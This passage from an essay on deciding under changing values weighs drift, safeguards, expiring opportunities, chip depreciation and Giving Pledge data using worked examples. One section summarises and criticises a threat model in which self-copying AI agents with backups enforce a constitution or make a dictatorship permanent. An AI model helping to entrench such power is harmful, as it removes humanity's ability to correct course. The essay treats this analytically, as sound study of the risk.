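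Suppose the young Russian could make a better gift by waiting, because in ten years he will know which villages can farm the land. By his present standards, a well-planned gift is worth 120, a gift made by signing the document today is worth 100, and keeping the land is worth 0. But when he is older, he will prefer to keep the land. If he is naive, he waits for the 120 and gets 0. If he is sophisticated, he foresees the change and signs today, which gets him 100. If he is unsure whether he will change, he should sign today when the chance of changing is above one in six.

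Adding an unwanted option, however, can change what a sophisticated chooser does. Offered only the well-planned gift and the gift under the document, the young man would choose the well-planned one. Once he also has the option of keeping the land later, he chooses the document, although he has no wish to keep the land. No single ranking of the three outcomes could produce both choices. Hammond calls such behaviour incoherent and shows, under special assumptions, that naive and sophisticated choice are both incoherent unless they coincide. Selden and Wei's *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives conditions under which they do coincide, so that naive and sophisticated consumers of a single good make the same plan and never revise it.

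Being sophisticated would help the young man get his way, but it doesn't show that he ought to. The older man could use the same method. If he expected to become a socialist again on his deathbed, he could put the estate in trust for his children while he still wanted them to have it.

### Changes that nobody can value beforehand

A sophisticated chooser has to predict what the change will be like, and the philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people always can. "Becoming a Vampire", the opening chapter of Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014), describes someone who has one chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it and recommend it, but they say that only a vampire can know what it is like. She can't compare the two lives, because she doesn't know what one of them would be like for her. Her friends' advice is suspect too, because they now have vampires' preferences.

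In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they can learn only by having it, and also changes what they care about or how they define themselves. Having a first child, emigrating and joining the army can all be transformative. Paul advises choosing based on whether one wants to discover who one will become. In a review of Paul's book, also titled *Transformative Experience* (2015), Bykvist takes this to mean valuing the discovery whether the experience itself turns out to be good or bad.

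Owning a great estate may well be transformative. Older landowners can assure the young Russian that he will be glad he kept the land, but like the vampires, they judge by preferences they acquired through the change. He therefore has good reason to discount their advice.

Paul's problem, though, arises for people who choose by what their lives would be like. The young Russian thinks the land ought to go to the peasants, however pleasant it would be to own it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that people can often choose appropriately without considering what the outcomes would be like, for instance when the stakes are moral. If he kept the land to find out who he would become, the peasants would have to go without it.

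The problem is more serious for an agent that doesn't know which ethical view is right, because some views may make full sense only to people who have lived by them. The foundation's staff might read for years about religious or communal life without learning what members value in it. They could find out by joining a community, but they might come back with different values or decide to stay. The foundation could reduce the risk by sending one person and leaving the others in charge of the money.

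Paul's critics reply that people can learn a lot in advance from similar experiences and from other people's reports. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Moss argues that people may not be able to infer their own chances even from a reliable statistic. If half of all young socialists who inherit land lose their ideals, the young Russian can't conclude that his own chance is one half unless he knows that he isn't exceptional. He may well be exceptional, since few young men ask their wives for such a promise.

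### Averaging the selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent more than a decade unsure whether to adopt a child, partly because being a parent might change what he valued. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018, a draft of his 2019 book) proposes that a person should decide as if on behalf of a group made up of their past, present and future selves. Each self has its own utility for each outcome. The person gives each self a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and chooses the option with the highest expected weighted average of the selves' utilities.

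Suppose the young Russian values giving the land away at 100 and keeping it at 0, and the older one has the opposite values. If the younger self has a weight of 0.6 and the older self 0.4, giving the land away is worth 60 and keeping it is worth 40, so the young man should sign the document. This could change if the older man valued keeping the land much more.

| Older self's utility for keeping the land | Older self's weight | Worth of giving it away | Worth of keeping it |
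|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 60 | 40 |
| 300 | 0.4 | 60 | 120 |
| 300 | 0.3 | 70 | 90 |
| 300 | 0.1 | 90 | 30 |

It would be strange if the older man could win by being greedier. In a similar case from Pettigrew, Fernando can irrevocably promise a tenth of his pension to effective charities, but he knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew answers that a self should count for less the further its relevant values are from the present self's. A greedier older self therefore has less weight, and Pettigrew thinks this balances its larger stake, so Fernando should still make the promise. The last two rows of the table show that this depends on how quickly the weight falls. Reducing it from 0.4 to 0.3 isn't enough to offset a tripling of the older man's stake.

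Pettigrew has another reason for giving less weight to distant values. If all selves counted equally, people could often raise their average by learning to like whatever they had. Suppose Aneri rates life as a conservation officer at 6 and life as a police officer at 2, but would come to rate police life at 18 if she joined. With equal weights for one past, one present and one future self, the police job averages about 7.3 and the conservation job 6, so equal weighting favours the police. Conservation is the better choice if her future self has a weight below one quarter. Pettigrew finds equal weights intolerable in harsher cases, where they could favour learning to approve of oppression over reducing it. They would also favour gathering wealth for the bad reason that rich people may come to enjoy being rich.

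However, distance doesn't distinguish improvement from corruption. Suppose the foundation once thought that wild species didn't matter and later found good reasons to protect them. Its new values might be as far from its old ones as a miser's would be, and would then get the same low weight.

Pettigrew averages the values of a person's different selves, but not their beliefs. All the selves want to believe what is true, so none of them can complain if the present self relies on the best evidence it has, which already takes account of what it expects to learn. Values have no such shared aim, at least if they are subjective. So if ethical views can be true or false, the foundation should want its better-informed successors to decide. If they are only preferences, the foundation is just waiting for its successors to want something else, and it has no obvious reason to prefer their wishes to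 its own.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objected in 2022 that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves as third parties, even though the difficulty is that they are the person's own. The method also assumes that people can compare how much an outcome matters to selves with different values. A similar problem arose in the firefighting robot's comparison of ethical theories.

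### The price of protection

The foundation can work out how much risk of drift to accept. If d is the chance that it will keep its 100 units instead of acting on what it learns, waiting is worth 100(1 − d). With equal credences, spending at once is worth 50, so waiting is better only if d is below 0.5, as before. The foundation can accept less risk if it is already fairly confident. With a credence of 0.9 in the view that it ought to relieve poverty, spending at once is worth 90, and waiting is better only if d is below 0.1.

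The foundation can also accept less risk of the holder changing if a changed holder would do harm. Suppose the changed holder would spend the money on something the foundation now considers bad, worth −50. Waiting is then worth 100 − 150d, and with equal credences the highest acceptable d falls from one half to one third.

A safeguard that removed all risk of drift would be worth up to 100d units. If d is one in five, the foundation should give up as many as 20 of its 100 units for it. But the available safeguards also take away some of its freedom to decide later.

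An irrevocable pledge gives up the most option value. If the foundation pledges everything to poverty relief, it can't drift from that purpose, but keeping the money is then worth no more than spending it at once. Stephen Girard, a merchant who died in 1831, left much of his fortune for a school in Philadelphia for poor, white, fatherless boys. His will guarded against moral progress as well as corruption, and the school admitted no Black pupils until 1968, after years of legal battles.

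The young Russian's document is less rigid, because he and his wife can revoke it together. The foundation could copy this by naming poverty relief as the default and letting its director and an outside trustee change the plan only if they agree. Suppose each has a one in five chance of drifting, independently. If the foundation ought to relieve poverty, the money is lost only if both have drifted, so the arrangement is worth 96. If it ought to protect species, the money is well spent only if neither has drifted, so the arrangement is worth 64. With equal credence in each, the average is 80, the same as with the director alone.

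Trustees can also drift from a donor's values, or seem to. Henry Ford II resigned from the board of the Ford Foundation in 1976, complaining that its work showed little appreciation of the capitalism that had paid for it. The foundation's staff could reply that they had learned where the money was most needed.

A third safeguard is a spending deadline. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at Sears, required his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948. A deadline stops a holder from keeping the money forever, but the answer may arrive too late. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of this happening. Suppose also that a holder who has drifted must still choose between the two causes by the deadline, but chooses carelessly and is right half the time. The table compares the arrangements when d is one in five.

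| What the foundation does | Worth with equal credences | Worth with a credence of 0.9 in poverty relief |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges everything to poverty relief | 50 | 90 |
| Waits with no safeguard | 80 | 80 |
| Waits, with a default and a trustee | 80 | about 93 |
| Waits, with a deadline | 86 | about 89 |

The deadline is best for a foundation that has no idea which view is right. An arrangement like the Russian's is best for one that is fairly confident but not certain, as he seems to be. It works only if the trustee's values don't change along with the director's. If they always did, the arrangement would be worth 80 in both columns. The young Russian's wife is a risky choice because, if he keeps the estate, she will live on it too, and her values may change with his.

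## Whether opportunities wait and options get used

A holder whose values never change can still wait too long. Suppose the foundation spends twenty years working out that it ought to protect a species, and the last member of the species dies in the nineteenth year. The foundation still has the money and the will to help, but it can no longer save the species. This is expiry: an opportunity closes while an agent waits to decide. Quasi-option value favours waiting because acting can destroy options, but waiting also destroys options when opportunities expire.

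The arithmetic is the same as for drift. If there is a 30 percent chance that the opportunities will have closed by the time the foundation learns which view is right, the expected value of waiting falls from 100 to 70.

### People who die before help comes

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. A donor who holds on to money for ten years while studying ethics can't use it to help the children who die in the meantime. Whether the donor has lost an opportunity depends on the ethical view. If all that matters is how many lives the money saves, saving a child in 2036 is as good as saving one in 2026, and the opportunity stays open as long as bed nets cost about the same. If the donor owes something to the children who are alive now, part of the opportunity is lost as those children die.

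Debts to particular people are the clearest case of opportunities that do not wait. In 2000 the German government and German companies set up a fund for people the Nazi state had forced to work. Between 2001 and 2007 it paid about €4.4 billion to roughly 1.7 million people. West Germany had been rich for decades by then, but most of the forced labourers had already died, and a larger fund could not have compensated them.

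An opportunity can also close because someone else has taken it. A donor who saved to help eradicate smallpox and was ready to give in 1981 would have found it already eradicated. If only results matter, the delay would have done little harm. Counting an expired opportunity as worth nothing therefore overstates the loss from waiting when other people are working on the same problem.

### Rules that settle early

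Influence over rules is often worth most while people are still writing them. In 1945 the founders of the United Nations gave five countries permanent seats on the Security Council and the power to block any change to the Charter. Most of Africa was under colonial rule at the time. African countries have gained a great deal of influence since independence, but none has a permanent seat.

Forethought argues in *Beyond Existential Risk* that something similar could happen to the whole world this century and last indefinitely. It uses the term "lock-in" for a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or for a course that leads to one. It considers lock-in this century at least as likely as human extinction, and describes two ways it could happen.

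The first involves artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Human institutions change partly because the people who run them die and their successors want something else. Digital agents could copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places, and check themselves against the original to see whether their goals had changed. If a government gave such agents the job of enforcing a constitution, the constitution might stay in force for as long as the agents survived.

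The other is the settlement of space. Stars are so far apart that an attacker might be unable to take a star system from much weaker defenders, who could also surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, whoever settled a system first could keep it, and their values and government would stay there too.

Present events can matter before either technology exists. Forethought imagines a dictator who can hold power for only ten years, but uses that time to find ways to hold it for another twenty. If artificial general intelligence arrives during those twenty years, the dictatorship becomes permanent.

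The main objection, which Forethought calls persistence skepticism, is that the effects of anything short of extinction eventually fade. History gives this some support. The Nazis promised a thousand-year Reich, but their regime lasted twelve years, and the Soviet Union lasted less than seventy. Forethought replies that these regimes lacked the means of lock-in that future regimes may have.

That reply is convincing about one cause of decay, the replacement of officials by people with other goals. It is less convincing about rivals, since a regime with perfectly stable goals can still lose a war. Copies and backups also don't show how agents would apply a constitution to situations its authors never imagined. Forethought compares the chance of lock-in with the chance of extinction without giving a figure for either, so an undecided foundation can't use the claim directly in its calculations.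 But lock-in needn't be permanent for expiry to matter to the foundation, since a regime that lasted only a century would still outlast the foundation's plans.

Forethought suggests several ways to postpone lock-in. Governments could make major treaties expire unless renewed, temporarily ban acquiring resources in space, or agree to develop artificial general intelligence more slowly. Delay also has drawbacks, for instance if the technology would have cured diseases. But these measures keep options open for everyone, while gathering resources does so mainly for whoever holds them.

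A foundation might do well to pay for such measures before it has settled its views. Suppose it has 100 units, and spending 10 would halve a 30 percent chance of expiry. It would then have an 85 percent chance of being able to use the remaining 90, which raises the expected value of waiting from 70 units to 76.5.

### Chips that age

Resources can lose their value too, and compute loses it unusually fast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that AI chip performance per inflation-adjusted dollar grew by about 49 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was about 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024 and close to 100 percent a year afterwards, when a new generation of Nvidia chips took over.

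At the average rate, computing power that costs 100 units today would cost 67 units after one year, 30 after three and 14 after five. If the resale price of chips fell just as fast, a foundation that bought 100 units' worth and left them idle would have 50 units left after 1.7 years. Even if it then learned for certain which ethical view was right, it would have done no better than by acting at once.

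Old chips can also become too expensive to run. Newer ones do more work with the same electricity, and many data centres have a limited supply of power. According to *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, a chip's resale value approaches zero once it costs more to power and cool than it can earn.

Experts disagree about how soon this happens. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, although companies spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts. In Fortune (2026), an analyst contrasts the chips with steel mills and railway tracks, which companies wrote off over 40 to 45 years. According to the National Law Review, the investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years is realistic, while Nvidia says its customers' experience supports four to six. Nvidia sells the chips and Burry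 had bet against its shares, so both had money at stake.

Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five at the start of 2025 because technology was developing faster, according to Clapham's *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (2025). Meta instead extended its estimate to 5.5 years, which lowered its reported depreciation for 2025 by $2.92 billion, according to figures Hudson Labs compiled from company disclosures.

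The strongest evidence against rapid ageing is the rental price of the H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. The price of renting one for a year rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that the H100 can still be the cheapest choice for training models, even though newer systems are better at running many of the largest ones. Epoch's measure shows how much computing a buyer gets for a dollar. When demand grows faster than supply, an old chip's rental price can rise even though a newer chip provides more computing per dollar.

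The shortage doesn't make chips a good way to store option value. Owners benefited from it by using their chips or renting them out, and a foundation that did the latter while it thought about ethics would be running a computing business. Someone who expects to need compute in five years would usually do better to hold money and buy later, though a shortage at that point could make compute hard to buy. SemiAnalysis describes customers competing to pay $14 an hour for newer chips on Amazon's cloud service.

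### The wine that always improves

If opportunities never closed and resources never aged, the foundation could wait indefinitely, but it might then never act. The philosopher John Pollock described this problem in *Noûs* in 1983, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. He imagines EverBetter wine, which keeps improving forever instead of eventually going bad as ordinary good wine does, and asks when its owner should drink it.

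The wine improves every day, so no day is the best one to drink it, and its immortal owner always has a reason to wait. But an owner who always waits will never taste the wine, which is worse than drinking it on the first day.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses several puzzles of this kind. In one, a man in Purgatory can earn two days in Heaven by first spending a day in Hell. He accepts. As he leaves Hell, he gets the same offer again, with the new days in Heaven added to those he has already earned. He accepts every time, so he spends eternity in Hell.

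In another, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking one more gives her more apple and never causes her expulsion by itself. If she decides on each piece separately, she takes them all and God expels her.

Eve can avoid this by binding herself in advance, for example to take the first million pieces and no more. A million isn't the best number, since a million and one would be better, but any finite number is better than taking them all. A plan she can revise doesn't help, because after the millionth piece she will have the same reason to take another as she had at the start.

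Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that someone who can't make a binding commitment may reason perfectly at every step and still end in disaster. They blame the inability to commit, not the ordinary theory of rational choice. Meacham (2010) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this defence has surprising implications for other disputes in decision theory and should be rejected. Whoever is right about rationality, the wine's owner should choose a day to drink it and make that choice hard to change.

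### When to stop waiting

When waiting carries risk, as it usually does, there may be a best time to stop. Suppose the foundation starts with an even chance of choosing the right view. Research raises that chance to 75 percent after one year, 83 percent after two and 87.5 percent after three. The chance keeps rising after that, but more and more slowly, and never reaches certainty. The table compares a world where the opportunities never close with one where there is a 3 percent chance each year that they will.

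| Years of research | Worth if opportunities never close | Worth with a 3% yearly risk of expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 75 | 72.8 |
| 2 | 83.3 | 78.4 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 79.9 |
| 4 | 90 | 79.7 |
| 10 | 95.5 | 70.4 |
| 25 | 98.1 | 45.8 |

The middle column is like the case of the EverBetter wine, since another year of research always helps. In the last column, the foundation should stop researching after three years. If the opportunities are still open then, choosing is worth 87.5, while waiting another year gives a 97 percent chance of 90, for an expected value of 87.3.

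The stopping rule is to choose as soon as waiting another year would put more at risk than it would add. It works here because each year adds less than the one before. It could mislead a foundation that expected little progress for four years and a decisive study in the fifth. That foundation would have to compare choosing now with waiting all five years.

The rule also fails if the gains from waiting don't shrink. Suppose the foundation's investments earn 7 percent a year after inflation. With a 3 percent risk of expiry, each further year raises the money's expected value by nearly 4 percent, so a foundation following the rule would never stop waiting. After a century the money would be worth about 41 times as much on average as at the start, but there would be a 95 percent chance that the opportunities had closed and it could achieve nothing. The foundation then has the same problem as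 in the wine example, and needs a date that it can't easily postpone.

### Safety nets and gift certificates

People can fall into the same trap when they choose jobs. Graduates of elite universities often take a job at a prestigious firm because it will make other jobs easier to get. Mihir Desai, who teaches finance at Harvard Business School, argued in a 2017 essay, "The Trouble with Optionality", that acquiring options can become a habit. In an interview carried by KSJD (2017), he warned that people who think they are maximising their options may find that they are "still there 20 years later". He thought the best things in life come from large, risky investments instead.

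Moontower Meta's *The Options Cage*, a blog post on the same theme, adds an argument from finance. Every buyer of a financial option needs a seller, so if people generally like having options, buyers will tend to pay too much. The argument applies to a young graduate competing with thousands of others for the same flexible job, who may have to accept long hours or dull work to get it. It doesn't apply to someone who puts off draining a wetland, since nobody has to sell them that option.

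Monday 8AM's *Too much optionality can be a bad thing*, which draws on the essay, accepts that keeping choices open is sometimes the best strategy and argues only against doing so by default. Neither Desai's interview nor the blogs measure how often people get stuck. Many graduates who stay in banking may simply like it.

Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy (2010) gave students gift certificates for a local pastry shop, some valid for three weeks and others for two months. The longer certificate offered every choice that the shorter one did, and the students who got it were more confident that they would use it. But only about 6 percent of them did, compared with about 31 percent of those with three weeks. The groups were small and little was at stake.

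### The Giving Pledge

The Giving Pledge allows a rough check on whether very rich people use the options their wealth gives them. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched it in 2010. Its signatories publicly promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or when they die.

Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, estimated how much the American signatories had given, counting a couple or family who signed together as one. Of the 57 who signed in 2010, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283 percent, or 166 percent after inflation. Only one living couple from that group, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half their wealth. They had given about $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left.

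These figures don't show that the others have broken their promise, because they can still keep it in their wills. The measure also falls when the stock market rises, because it divides a person's gifts by those gifts plus their present wealth. Someone who gave away 20 of their 100 units, and whose other 80 then tripled in value, would have given a fifth of their fortune at the time but only 8 percent by this measure.

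Signatories who have died provide a better test because they can no longer change their minds. Of the 22 Americans among them, Collins and colleagues count eight who gave away at least half, in life or by will, and 13 who did not. The remaining one is apparently Chuck Feeney, who gave away his whole $8 billion fortune while alive. So eight or nine of the 22 kept the promise, although some estates were still being settled.

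The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) describes the institute that published the study as a progressive think tank. The institute favours stricter rules on philanthropy. It had to rely on public records and press reports because the Pledge doesn't track gifts. But any errors would have to be large to raise the count from eight or nine of the 22 to a majority.

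We can't conclude that a foundation has a 60 percent chance of drifting. A signatory who gave away 40 percent counts as having failed, though they gave far more than most people ever will. Others may have given less to leave more to their children, which they might defend on ethical grounds. Signing is also a weaker predictor of giving than one might expect. Fortune (2026) reports that George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76 percent of his wealth and Buffett 30 percent, though Buffett has given more in dollars.

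About 80 percent of the $206 billion that the 2010 signatories had given went to private foundations, usually their own, rather than directly to working charities. Such a gift prevents the donor from spending the money on personal luxuries but leaves the choice of cause open. It therefore protects against some kinds of drift and hardly at all against expiry. Still, the typical foundation of a living signatory paid out 9.2 percent of its assets in 2023, well above the legal minimum.

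In May 2025 Gates announced that he would give nearly all his remaining wealth to his foundation, which will spend everything over twenty years and then close.

### Options that fail when people need them

Some people apply the advice to decide later to human extinction. They don't know whether humanity's long-run future will contain more good than suffering, so they aren't sure how much preventing extinction matters. But extinction is irreversible, while a surviving humanity could still choose to die out, or to stay on Earth instead of spreading through space. They conclude that humanity should survive now and let wiser descendants decide.

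Oswald-Drummond (2023), in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, objects that the people in charge of a terrible future would be unlikely to make that choice. They would have to reflect carefully, care about the victims and coordinate well enough to change course, and a world run by people who could do all that would probably not be so terrible.

The essay draws on an argument about settling space from an earlier article by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz. Descendants who would give up space for moral reasons would need good values and little selfishness, but people like that would probably settle it fairly decently. Most of the expected harm comes from futures under indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't use the option to give up space.

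For example, suppose that settling space would turn out to be a mistake, worth −20 under good rulers and −200 under callous ones, and that the two kinds of ruler are equally likely. Without any chance to reconsider, the expected value is −110. If good rulers use the option to stay at home, which is worth 0, but callous rulers settle anyway, the expected value is −100, so the option removes less than a tenth of the expected harm. It would remove all of it if callous rulers used it too.

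Lukas Gloor, whom Oswald-Drummond quotes, says the worst futures may come about because things pass a point of no return by accident, without anyone choosing them after long reflection. Anthony DiGiovanni, also quoted, adds that once people have settled distant stars, they may be too far apart to coordinate on any moral aim.

Some option value remains despite these arguments. Gloor accepts that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Even after careful reflection, there may be harm left to prevent, and descendants who know more about the universe may discover that they can relieve suffering that would otherwise continue. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that preventing extinction is worthwhile overall, mainly for reasons other than option value. Oswald-Drummond doesn't suggest making extinction more likely, and recommends putting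 some effort into making the future better if humanity survives.

One reader of the essay pointed out that its title seems to reject option value in general, although the essay disputes only the argument about extinction. Another thought that the appeal to option value works best when a person keeps their own options open, because humanity as a whole may choose quite differently from what that person would want. On that reasoning the foundation is better placed than humanity, since its founders can choose their successors and write the rules. But it partly shares the problem, because if its money becomes most important when the world is going badly, its trustees may then be frightened, under pressure or no longer in control.

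### Both risks together

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the foundation will drift and keep its 100 units, and a 30 percent chance that the opportunities will close before it learns which view is right. With only one of these risks, waiting is worth 70, which is more than the 50 it gets by spending at once. If both risks exist and are independent, the chance that neither happens is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, so waiting is worth 49 and the foundation should spend at once.

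The margin is so small that the answer depends on whether the risks are independent. Adding the two risks gives 60 percent, but this double-counts the futures in which both things go wrong. The more often they happen together, the more futures remain in which neither does.

| Chance that both happen | Chance of expiry if the foundation has drifted | Worth of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 40 |
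| 9% (independent) | 30% | 49 |
| 10% | 33% | 50 |
| 18% | 60% | 58 |
| 30% | 100% | 70 |

We should expect some overlap, because both risks grow the longer the answer takes. Suppose there is an even chance that the answer comes quickly, with no risk of either, and an even chance that it comes late, with an independent 60 percent risk of each. Each risk is still 30 percent overall, but both happen in 18 percent of cases and waiting is worth 58. A single event can also bring about both, as when a regime closes off a cause and frightens the foundation's trustees into abandoning it.

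The risks could also be negatively correlated. A foundation that gathers influence to keep a valley's future undecided may lower the chance of expiry but raise the chance that power changes its staff. If drift happened only where the opportunities had stayed open, waiting would be worth 40.

These figures all assume that money does equal good in every future, which the objection about option value denies. Suppose both risks always occur together, so that waiting is worth 70, but the 30 percent of futures where they occur are also those where early money would have done the most good, perhaps by shaping rules before they were settled. If early money would do three times as much good in those futures as in the others, spending now is worth 80, with 45 coming from those futures and 35 from the others. The foundation should spend now whenever early money would do more than about 2.3 times as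 much good in those futures as in the others.
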